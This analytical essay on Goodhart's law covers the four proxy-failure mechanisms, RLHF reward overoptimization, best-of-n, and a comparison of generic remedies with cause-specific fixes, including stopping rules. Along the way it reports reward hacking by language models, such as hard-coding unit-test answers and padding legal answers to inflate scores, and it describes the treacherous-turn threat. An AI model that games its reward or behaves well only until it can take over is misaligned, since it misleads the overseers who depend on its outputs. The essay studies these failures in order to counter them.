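# Generic limits on proxy optimization and fixes tailored to the cause

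## Proxies, goals and the four ways they come apart

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. It applies wherever people want something that is hard to observe and aim for something easier to count instead, as they do in much of public policy, medicine, business, education and AI training. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, which the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) lists as the first reference to the law, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, turned this into "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The version most people quote is from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target,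 it ceases to be a good measure."

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Learning is the goal (G), and the number of questions is the proxy (M), the measure that stands in for the goal. Optimization pressure is how strongly anyone selects or changes things to raise the proxy, and here it grows with the share of the grade at stake. Before the announcement, the number of questions was a fair sign of who was learning. Afterwards, students have a reason to ask questions for the marks, including questions that disrupt the lesson.

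*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguishes four mechanisms by which proxies fail, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives each a simple formal model. Researchers disagree about whether a designer needs to know which mechanism is at work or can take the same precautions against all four.

### Reward models, best-of-n and reward hacking

Developers of language models want answers that people would judge good, but nobody can write that quality down as a formula. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use them to train a reward model,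 which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting human approval. Last, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers. The reward model's output is the proxy, and the length of the last step is one measure of the optimization pressure. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

A policy maps a prompt to a probability distribution over answers. The reference policy is the language model before optimization. Developers commonly keep the new model close to it with a KL penalty. They subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The same paper describes a method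 used in many experiments. Because human judgement is expensive, researchers replace the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which lets them track the proxy and the stand-in for the goal at the same time.

Users can also optimize against a reward model without further training. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses best-of-n, in which the user draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them all with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The number n is the optimization pressure. A reward model learns from typical answers and is accurate, if at all, on those, so when n is very large, best-of-n can return answers that score well but are poor.

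The terms overoptimization and reward hacking overlap. Overoptimization is raising the proxy past the point where the goal stops improving or gets worse. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designer would not endorse. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists well-known cases, including an agent in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points and never finishes the race, and language models that hard-code the expected answers to pass unit tests (automatic checks on a piece of code) instead of writing the general program they were asked for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimizing the proxy must lower expected true reward.

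*Better Call Reward* (2026) studied a legal reasoning model whose smoothed proxy reward rose from -0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed around zero. The answers got longer, many running up to the generation limit, and some added citations and legal jargon that had been almost absent before. The strict definition would leave out a result like this because true quality did not fall, but the wider sense of reward hacking covers it because nobody who wanted better legal reasoning would endorse the outcome.

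### Regressional Goodhart: selecting for noise

The simplest model is M = G + noise, where the noise is normally distributed. Picking the option with the highest M favors both high G and positive noise, so the winner's G is predictably lower than its M.

Suppose that G and the noise are independent and normal, with mean zero and equal variance. On average, half of any score M is then noise, so an option that scores 4 has an expected G of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected G of 3. In general, the expected G is M times the variance of G, divided by the sum of the variances of G and the noise. Stronger selection widens the gap between M and expected G, from 2 points to 3 in this example, but expected G keeps rising.

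Garrabrant illustrates it with basketball. Height correlates with ability and directly helps, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. He considers this mechanism the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid. In the model, it is hard to avoid because every inexact measure contains some noise, so there is always a shortfall, and it is benign because the highest-scoring option is still the best bet.

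### Extremal Goodhart: leaving the familiar range

Here, options with an extreme M may differ in kind from the ordinary options where people observed the link between M and G. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11". A pituitary disorder made him that tall, he needed leg braces to walk, and he would have struggled to play basketball.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the mechanism in two. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some threshold a:

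G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

If a = 100, x = 0 and y = -50, the proxy M equals the goal G up to a score of 100. When M rises to 101, G drops from 100 to 51. G then rises one point for each point of M, so it doesn't return to 100 until M reaches 150. Data from scores of 100 or below would not reveal the drop, however much of it was collected.

In the other variety, model insufficiency, the same relationship holds throughout, but people have learned only an approximation of it. For example, they might fit a straight line to a curve because the curvature is too slight to notice in the range they observed. Selecting for a high M then moves them into a range where the curvature dominates.

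Garrabrant also has a geometric version, which shows how optimization pressure alone can cause the failure. Each option is a point on a plot with M on one axis and G on the other. The two are correlated, and only points inside a large circle around the average are feasible. If we draw points at random and keep the one with the highest M, more draws at first give a winner that is higher on both. With enough draws, however, the winner comes from the far edge of the circle, where M is at its maximum and G is back at its average, because the limits of what is feasible now determine the result instead of the correlation.

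Best-of-n follows the same procedure with answers instead of points. Training can go wrong in a similar way. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a high proxy reward accompanies real quality at first, but strong optimization then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

### Causal Goodhart: changing the proxy without moving the goal

Both mechanisms so far can affect someone who only chooses among existing options. Manheim and Garrabrant call this person the regulator, who sets a threshold c and accepts only states of the world where M is at least c. Raising c increases the pressure but doesn't change any of the states. Garrabrant's example of pure selection is choosing an algorithm by its performance on test inputs, which doesn't affect how well any of the algorithms performs. Best-of-n is also pure selection, because the n answers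 exist before anyone ranks them.

When the regulator instead intervenes to raise M, whether G also rises depends on how the two are causally related. In Garrabrant's example, someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. Sampling people who play well would turn up tall ones, but practising doesn't make anyone taller. Causal Goodhart therefore disappears if the regulator samples cases where M is already high instead of raising M.

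The plainest form is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. A teacher goes into the records and changes the test scores. M takes whatever value the teacher enters, G stays where it was, and the scores no longer carry information about learning. They describe two further forms:

- The regulator intervenes on an intermediary, a variable on the causal path between G and M. Fixing that variable cuts the path, so M can rise while G does not change.
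- The regulator intervenes on a shared cause of M and G. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, scores on two different tests may both go up, but the correlation between them will probably fall, because the skill that linked them no longer varies much from student to student. The students may well be better off. It is further pushing on the same measure that can become useless or harmful.

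Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) reserves the causal label for actions that alter the causal structure, such as getting rid of birds because they eat crops, when the birds also eat other pests. A regulator who misunderstands the structure but only selects will instead suffer a worse case of regressional or extremal Goodhart.

Opinions differ on how serious this is for AI. In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example and thought such errors were easy to avoid. Manheim replied that working out causal structure is computationally hard, and that errors that don't show up in narrow tests should be expected once AI systems act freely in complex environments. The hard-coded answers to unit tests seem to be a fair example, because the model makes the tests pass directly without making the program more useful.

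### Adversarial Goodhart: another agent knows the metric

This mechanism needs a second agent with a goal of its own. Aspiring players who know that a scout judges them by height can lie about their height. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), reports subtler behaviour among academics and managers under performance pressure. They manage their publication portfolios, fit research topics to what they think journals expect, and respond strategically to student satisfaction systems. Some are only trying to survive in a demanding system, so the second agent need not be malicious.

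Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes. In one, the regulator offers no incentive and the agent acts first. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is whatever else the metric picks up. The agent, whose goal is G_A, knows this and selects on its own metric, M_A = G_A · X.

A simple example shows how the product works. Suppose X and G_A can each be +1 or -1, which makes four kinds of option. The agent discards the two kinds in which the signs differ, since their product is negative. The regulator then selects for a high M_R and so, other things equal, favours options with X = +1. All the remaining options with X = +1 also have G_A = +1, so the regulator unknowingly favours options that are good for the agent. If the agent had discarded nothing, half of the options with X = +1 would have been bad for it.

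On the other route, the regulator creates the problem by rewarding the agent for raising the metric, which changes the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M_R. The agent now gains from anything that raises the metric, including a rise in X that doesn't advance G_R. The standard example, which may not be true, comes from colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

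Garrabrant also classes the "treacherous turn", one of the central worries about advanced AI, as adversarial. In a treacherous turn, an AI system does what people want until it has the power to take over, then pursues something else. The proxy is good behaviour in training, and a system with other aims has a strong reason to behave well during training.

### Mixed cases

The four types often occur together, and an adversary typically exploits the other three. It can add to the noise in a measure, steer the regulator towards extreme cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal fails, or tamper with the causes of the score. Garrabrant points out that extreme cases are especially convenient for an adversary, because manipulating a few options with very high proxy values is easier than manipulating every option.

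The label can also depend on who is acting. Manheim and Garrabrant class the failure as causal if the teacher who changes the scores runs the system, and as adversarial if the teacher is an employee whom somebody else judges by those scores. In AI training, either label can fit. If a language model hard-codes its answers, the developer's own optimization produced that model, which suggests a causal failure. But the model, like the cobra breeders, was also rewarded for a high M, which suggests an adversarial one. The better label depends on how far one is willing to treat the model as an agent with a goal.

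All four models assume that there is a definite G from which the proxy can depart. Manheim warns that when a committee whose members want different things adopts a metric as a compromise, there may be no coherent goal behind it. Sriraman and Block raise a similar doubt about reward models. Training data usually record only which of two answers somebody preferred, not a numerical quality for either, so it is unclear whether a "true reward" exists beyond the ranking. They prefer to measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks the optimized model's answer over another model's, with ties counting half.

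## The case for remedies that ignore the cause

A designer who sees a score rise while quality stalls rarely knows which mechanism is responsible. Even a full description of the failure may not identify the cause, as when a language model hard-codes its answers to unit tests. One response is to apply the same five generic remedies whatever the cause: stop optimizing early, limit the optimizer's strength, improve the measure, use several measures, and have people check samples.

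The argument for relying on them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every Goodhart failure needs pressure on a proxy that differs from the goal.
2. Each of the five remedies reduces either the pressure or the difference. Early stopping and bounded optimization reduce the pressure. Better measurement, several metrics and spot-checks reduce the difference.
3. In practice, designers usually don't know the cause, or several causes operate together.
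4. Classifying failures therefore adds little to the choice of remedy.

Manheim and Garrabrant accept something close to the first premise, even though they devised the classification. They write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and in their models nothing goes wrong until somebody selects, intervenes or offers a reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the third premise some support. The researchers optimized against a proxy reward model while tracking a gold one. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. That failure is causal, but the researchers expected it to look much like a regressional one in their experiments, so a developer with only the score curves would struggle to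 identify the mechanism. The researchers did not expect to capture adversarial Goodhart at all, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy.

### The lesson from overfitting

The strongest statement of the generic position comes from machine learning. *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) treats Goodhart's law as a broader form of overfitting, which happens when a model keeps improving on its training examples after it has stopped improving on new ones. For example, the goal might be accuracy on a set of test images. Researchers can't train the model on those images, so they train it on others, using a proxy for accuracy that is easier to optimize. At first both the proxy and the goal improve. Once the model has exploited the similarity between them, the goal stops improving, and with further training it often gets worse, sometimes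 far worse than with no optimization at all. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law. He thinks it mostly holds regardless of the goal, the proxy or the model's design, though he admits in a footnote that this glosses over a lot of variation.

The standard treatments don't depend on those details either. Regularization adds a penalty during training, often on the squared size of the model's parameters. The penalty doesn't describe the bad behaviour, and according to Sohl-Dickstein it doesn't have to, because almost any penalty on departures from the typical works well. Early stopping means tracking the model's performance on examples kept out of training and ending training when that performance starts to get worse, even if the training score is still improving. He calls this the single most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting.

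He then suggests equivalents for institutions. A court could charge each organization a fee proportional to the square of the number of lawsuits it files, which would discourage unusual use of the courts without anyone deciding which suits were abusive. Exchanges could suspend trading whenever volatility passes a threshold. Teachers could hold tests at random times, so that cramming helps less. He says he doesn't think all the suggestions in one group are good ideas. His evidence that generic remedies work comes from training models.

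*Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that many cases of overfitting are instances of extremal Goodhart, so success against overfitting is good evidence about that mechanism and weaker evidence about the other Goodhart mechanisms. In particular, students and managers respond to a metric, whereas training images don't change in response to the model.

Two of the remedies in Sohl-Dickstein's analogy are also opposites, making the model smaller and making it much bigger, and choosing between them takes some knowledge of why the model is failing. In a toy experiment, he fits models to ten data points. The model with 4 parameters is too weak to fit the points exactly but gives a smooth approximation. The one with 10,000 parameters fits them exactly and is also smooth in between. The one with 10 parameters can only just fit them, and it takes extreme values everywhere else. Shrinking the 10-parameter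 model to 4 parameters or expanding it to 10,000 therefore improves it, but cutting the 10,000-parameter model to 10 makes it much worse. Sohl-Dickstein says that the equivalent of making the model much bigger would be a terrible idea for institutions, because it would make them blindly better at pursuing the wrong goals.

### The generic position in practice

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarizes the four mechanisms and then makes recommendations that don't refer to them. It advises organizations to use several metrics, combine them with qualitative accounts, and involve the people the system affects most. One of its examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring.

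The problems in the case studies have quite different causes. English hospitals had targets for waiting times in emergency departments, and some met them by cancelling operations to free up staff, or by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Officially, 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. The survey exposed the problem without anyone having to know which trick a hospital had used, which is a point in favour of generic checks.

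In another case, researchers looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke, and found accidental injuries and colonoscopies among them. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, been tested and received a stroke diagnosis, rather than who had had a stroke, so the model had mostly learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. More metrics from the same records would probably have had the same flaw, so somebody had to work out how strokes get recorded in the data.

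*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the 2026 survey, prefers "structural" measures to "ad-hoc behavioral patches", because chasing one artifact after another is unsustainable and a filter built from known hacks misses new ones. It still matches its structural measures to three broad causes. It recommends more detailed rewards where the reward reduces a complex aim to a single number, limits on how far the model drifts where the optimizer is too strong, and an updated evaluator where the model has moved beyond what the evaluator was built to judge. It also reports that modelling and correcting a bias towards long answers often works better than generic robustness training, and that reducing optimization pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward. A designer can therefore accept the survey's objection to treating symptoms one at a time and still want to know the cause.

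### Three claims in one

"Classification adds little" could mean any of these:

- Generic remedies help under every mechanism.
- Generic remedies are the best choice under every mechanism.
- Finding out which mechanism is at work costs more than it is worth.

The first two premises support the claim that generic remedies help only if reducing pressure or narrowing the gap always does some good. Even then, they give no reason to think these remedies are the best available, since a remedy that removes part of a problem can be worse than one that removes all of it.

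The claim about effort can be true even if the claim about the best choice is false, because a targeted fix might work slightly better but take months to find. The third premise doesn't establish the claim about effort, though, since a cause that is usually unknown may still be easy to discover. People who argue about generic remedies can easily end up arguing about different claims. An experiment in which a targeted fix beats a generic one refutes the claim that generic remedies are always best, but not the other two.

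### When less pressure is the wrong advice

Even the modest claim that generic remedies always help runs into trouble with Garrabrant's own advice, which differs from one mechanism to the next.

For purely regressional failure, he recommends taking the option with the highest proxy value, which is still the best choice. In the earlier example with equal variances, a designer who settles for a score of 4 when a 6 is available gives up one point of expected G and gains only a smaller gap between M and G, which has no value in itself. A designer who also needs an accurate estimate can calculate the expected goal for a given score, or choose with one proxy and estimate with a second whose errors are independent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat and suggests "just use Bayes!", which means discounting the score for the noise it probably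 contains.

For extremal failure, Garrabrant's advice is close to the generic advice. He suggests choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that the option lies in a drastically different domain from the one where people learned the proxy. Regularization and quantilizers can both do this. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the best one.

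For causal failure, the designer should select among existing cases where possible. If an intervention is necessary, the designer should first use statistical methods to check that the proxy causes the goal. Reducing optimization pressure saves effort but doesn't solve the problem. For example, someone who took up basketball to get taller won't grow by practising less, because playing basketball doesn't affect height.

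Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret from human adversaries, for instance by not telling employees which metrics the firm uses. He doubts that secrecy would work against a superintelligent adversary, and his only other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it extremely hard. Suppose someone wants to go to Mars and runs a complicated search for plans. An adversary within the search might propose building a superintelligence that gets the person to Mars and also kills them. If the search instead looks for the fastest possible way to Mars, a plan with an added harmful goal may lose to a faster plan without one. Garrabrant stresses that this is not a good technique but simply all he has, and he expects the winning plan to include accelerations that no human could survive.

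So optimizing less suits extremal failure, has a drawback in regressional failure, doesn't fix causal failure, and might be the opposite of what's needed against a very capable adversary. I put little weight on the last point because Garrabrant is so tentative about it.

The regressional case is a firm counterexample only to early stopping and bounded optimization. A better measure still helps in that case, and Garrabrant recommends proxies that correlate more closely with the goal.

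Better measurement may also have limits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes agents that shift their effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers from agents that make their outputs harder to evaluate. Improving the evaluation helps against the first kind. A sufficiently capable agent of the second kind could erode the improvement, though this part of the paper is conjecture.

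### Is regressional failure Goodhart's law at all?

Defenders of generic remedies can reply that the counterexample doesn't count. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's post, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart. Suppose that taller players are better on average all the way up to seven feet, and that none of the other three mechanisms is present. Choosing by height won't find the best player. But height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a measure among the very tall. It hasn't ceased to be a good measure, as Strathern's version requires, and the regularity hasn't collapsed, as Goodhart's requires. (The correlation coefficient does usually fall when one looks only at a narrow range of heights, but the author doesn't think Garrabrant meant that.)

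The author says one could either drop the regressional category and keep the other three, or widen the definition of Goodhart's law to cover any failure to optimize a goal through an imperfect proxy. The author prefers a definition that excludes the obvious error that comes from an imperfect correlation, because the term suggests something going unexpectedly wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant disagree and call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four.

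If the reply succeeds, it removes the clearest case in which reducing optimization pressure does harm, and the claim that generic remedies help against every Goodhart failure looks much safer. But a designer whose proxy has started to outrun the goal must still decide whether to stop or carry on. Carrying on is right if the gap is only noise. To know whether it is, the designer has to diagnose the cause by ruling out the other mechanisms.

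Noise can also be harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large errors occur. Over-optimizing is useless for the goal under what they call the weak Goodhart's law and harmful under the strong one, and long tails make harm more likely. Taking the highest score is safe in the normal model because very large errors are so rare there. A designer who calls the error "noise" without knowing anything about its tail can't assume that taking the highest score is safe.

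### The price of a diagnosis

There is better evidence that a fix for a correctly diagnosed bias can shift optimization pressure elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model, with a penalty for every token to correct a known bias towards long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident. Its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and didn't change on a multiple-choice test. In runs without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the shift.

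Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than relocated it. They prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish removal from relocation, even for an evaluator who knows the true reward. Evaluators can find out by examining the answers that the model gives after optimization and tracking several features at once, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A targeted fix therefore takes more work than it seems to, but this is hardly a reason to stop diagnosing, since they recommend a more thorough diagnosis.

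A designer can also use generic remedies earlier, limiting optimization pressure before there is any failure to diagnose. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failure often comes with little or no warning, because the system behaves very differently outside familiar conditions.

### Manheim's strategies for better metrics

Manheim takes a position between the two sides. He separates three problems but doesn't ask designers to identify one of the four mechanisms. The metric may relate too loosely to the goal, the metric may change the system (often because people game it), or the goal itself may be unclear or contested.

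His example of the second problem starts from the fact that students who sit near the front of a class typically get better grades. If the teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the pattern will probably disappear, because the seats didn't cause the good grades. If the teacher instead announces marks for sitting at the front, students will compete for those seats. Keeping the rule secret would reduce the competition, but it wouldn't help the teacher who moved the weakest students, because nobody in that class is gaming anything.

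Manheim intends his list of strategies to be exhaustive. The table gives the main problem that each one answers, along with a drawback.

| Strategy | Problem it answers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the goal is coherent | Unclear goals, which lead people to measure whatever is convenient | Some goals stay unclear |
| Structured discussion and compromise | Conflicting goals | Too laborious for many small decisions |
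| Causal forethought | A metric that doesn't cause the goal | Causal relationships are hard to discover |
| Pre-gaming (imagining how people will cheat) | Gaming | Rules against each trick can take away useful discretion |
| Monitoring behaviour | Metrics that go wrong over time | Works best when cheating is easy to spot |
| Diversification | A single metric that fits the goal poorly; gaming | Complexity, and weaker motivation |
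| Secret metrics | Gaming | People work out the metric; trust suffers |
| Choosing part of the metric afterwards | Gaming | Late feedback and apparent unfairness |
| Randomization | Gaming | Rewards follow the goal less closely |
| Human judgement | Gaming of easily counted quantities | Expensive, and open to flattery |
| Limiting the metric to a minimum standard | Too much pressure | Complacency, or a limit that becomes a target |
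| Abandoning measurement | Metrics that do more harm than good | Part of the system may go unmanaged |

Most of the five generic remedies appear here in some form, but so do strategies that make sense only once the designer has some idea of the problem. Secrecy can't settle a disagreement about goals, and a committee that agrees on its goals can still choose a metric that is easy to game. Even limits can go wrong in ways that depend on the setting. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could, and Manheim thinks crews may now be more overworked than before.

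He also weighs each strategy against four things that people want from a metric: quick feedback, simplicity, fairness and resistance to corruption. Secret metrics do badly on fairness, for example, and fairness matters more to a public authority than to a private firm. These trade-offs give designers a reason not to adopt every precaution. Pre-gaming is a form of diagnosis, but it doesn't require an experiment or a causal model. People only have to be willing to spend some time imagining how they would cheat.

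## Deciding when to stop optimizing

Early stopping requires a signal to watch, a rule for when to stop, and enough knowledge of the goal to set that rule. It may therefore not be the easiest of the five generic remedies, even though people only have to do less of something.

In AI training, the signal is usually the model's score on a test not used in training. Developers save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) at each test, so they can stop when the scores fall and go back to the copy that scored best.

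*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave developers of language models a reason to choose a stopping point. As optimization increased, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this pattern appears in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the study as finding a less pronounced decline with larger reward models and more training data. A stopping point that suits one reward model may therefore be wrong for another.

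### Choosing a signal and a rule

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares stopping rules in a simulated computing service that runs many training jobs at once. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined because of reward hacking. In the other 40%, which were healthy, quality kept improving to the end. A good rule stops the runs with reward hacking without stopping the healthy ones.

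| Rule | Hacking runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after two falls in a row in the test score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every run at a fixed point | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The training loss, which the training algorithm tries to reduce, levels off at about the same stage in both kinds of run, so it is of little use for telling them apart. The reward model's score is no better, since it keeps rising during hacking.

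Stopping after one fall in quality ended 127 of the 200 jobs, stopping after two ended 93, and stopping after four ended only two. Stopping after one fall risked ending healthy runs because of a chance dip. The simulated developers tested quality every 15% of a run, so there was hardly time for four falls after a peak past the halfway mark. More frequent tests allow earlier stopping but take more resources.

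These figures probably overstate how well the rule works. Zhang and colleagues generated the quality curves from formulas, so a lasting decline always meant hacking, and they have not yet tested the rule on records of real training runs. When they made the test scores much noisier, the rule caught only 70% of the hacking runs and stopped 14% of the healthy ones.

The signal also has to track the goal more closely than the proxy does. Developers would train on such a signal directly if it were fast and cheap enough to use at every step. In practice it isn't, as with human ratings, but early stopping lets them use it sparingly. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score still optimizes for the signal a little, so that score will be slightly too high.

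### Where the best stopping point lies

How much early stopping helps depends on the mechanism. Regressional Goodhart is no reason to stop, at least in the simple noise model. Suppose the proxy score M is G plus noise, where G and the noise are independent and normal, each with mean zero and variance one, and someone uses best-of-n with n = 10. M then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winning M averages 1.54 × 1.41, about 2.18. On average, half of any score is noise, so the winner's expected G is 1.09.

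The same calculation gives an expected G of 1.77 for n = 100 and 2.29 for n = 1,000. Someone who stops at 10 draws to be safe from Goodhart's law gives up 1.2 points of G compared with 1,000 draws and gets nothing in return. The gains shrink, from 0.68 for the first tenfold increase to 0.52 for the next, so at some point another draw costs more than it is worth. That point depends on the price of computing, not on the gap between M and G.

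Early stopping is best suited to extremal Goodhart. Suppose that G = M - 0.15M², but people have seen only values of M between 0 and 1. In that range, G rises from 0 to 0.85 and stays within 0.04 of a straight line. The slope of G is 1 - 0.3M, which falls to zero at M = 3.33, where G peaks at 1.67. By M = 6.67, G is back to zero, although extending the straight line would give 5.67.

That maximum is hard to find in advance. If the true coefficient were 0.10 instead of 0.15, the best M would be 5 instead of 3.33, but the two curves differ by at most 0.05 when M is between 0 and 1. They would be hard to tell apart using slightly noisy data from this ordinary range, so the developer has to watch G as M rises.

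With causal Goodhart, if raising M has no effect on G, the best amount of optimization is none. The usual stopping rule works badly here because G stays flat instead of falling. This happened in *Better Call Reward*, where the true reward stayed around zero while the proxy climbed. A rule that stops the run after two falls in a row then responds only to measurement error. If the errors are independent, any three successive readings have a one-in-six chance of coming out in descending order, so chance alone will probably trigger the rule eventually.

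An adversarial problem calls for limiting the stake, meaning how much the other agent gains by raising the metric. In the cobra story, suppose hunting a wild cobra costs 3 rupees' worth of effort and breeding one costs 5. A reward of 4 rupees makes people hunt rather than breed. A reward above 5 makes breeding profitable too. If breeding costs only 2, no reward works, because any reward large enough to make people hunt also makes breeding profitable.

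A reward that works at first can also stop working. Wild cobras get harder to find as their numbers fall, and hunting one may become harder than raising one. In most institutions, the difficulty of honest work and of cheating also varies from person to person, and the people who set the reward don't know how much. They can raise it gradually and watch for gaming, but the agents may be able to influence the signs they watch for, with a treacherous turn as the extreme case.

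### Finding the peak with samples of the goal

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways true reward can change as n grows in best-of-n. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold.

To find the n that gives the highest expected true reward in best-of-n sampling, a developer scores a sample of answers with both the proxy and a better measure, such as a more expensive reward model. The developer then ranks the answers by proxy score, converts the ranks to percentiles, and calculates the expected true reward for each n. Suppose true reward equals the percentile (from 0 to 1) for most answers, but the top 5% by proxy score are worthless. The expected true reward is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹, which peaks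 at 0.62 when n is 4. At n = 50 it is only 0.07, because there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 answers is in the worthless group, and best-of-n will then pick a worthless answer.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested this with trained reward models. They used an established reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller proxy models on its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels made noisy. When hacking appeared, they could find an n that avoided it. The best choice was not to optimize when the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout.

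They present a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n increases, whatever the true reward is. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose that true reward is 0 for answers in the bottom half by proxy score, 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 0 between the 90th and 99th, and 1 in the top 1%. If we pick the answer with the highest proxy score from n draws, the expected true reward is 0.41 for n = 1, 0.63 for n = 3, 0.29 for n = 25 and 0.99 for n = 500, so it has at least two turning points.

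A developer who stopped at the first decline would end up with only 0.63. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, G also drops with the change of regime but eventually rises above its old level. Calculating the whole curve from the sample is therefore safer than looking for one turning point, though a sample of ordinary size contains few answers from the extreme top.

### Why the tail of the error matters

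The advice never to stop optimizing under regressional Goodhart assumed normally distributed noise. Suppose instead that a fault in the scoring system replaces one score in a thousand with a huge random number unrelated to quality. If any of the n candidates has a faulty score, best-of-n picks a candidate with a faulty score, and its expected G is zero.

| Candidates (n) | Expected G, normal noise only | Expected G, with the fault |
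|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The error is still unrelated to the goal, so the mechanism is still regressional. But the best n is now between 100 and 200, and with 10,000 candidates selecting no longer helps. A developer who had tried only 10 candidates would barely have noticed the fault.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this more generally by examining the correlation between M and G among options with very high M. With normal noise, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. In the example with equal variances, it is 0.71 overall and about 0.25 among the 0.1% of options with the highest M. Expected G is still higher in that group than at any lower level of M.

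With exponential noise, which has a heavier tail, expected G can stop rising. Suppose G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise is exponential with a mean of 0.1. Once M is above 1, a higher score is less likely than a lower one by the same factor for every value of G, so it gives no further information about G. Expected G therefore stays at 0.90 however much higher the cutoff is set. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart.

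Optimization becomes harmful when errors follow a power law, which makes enormous errors rare, but much more common than in the exponential case. If the error distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores. A very high score then almost certainly comes from an enormous error and provides little information about G, so expected G falls back towards its average for a randomly chosen option.

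For thick tails, a rough limit on selectivity is that people shouldn't keep a smaller fraction of the options than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. Even when M and G have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%, about as selective as picking the better of two. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, or roughly the best of seven. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would be far too cautious for normal noise, as the normal-noise column of the table shows, so it helps to find out which kind of tail the error has.

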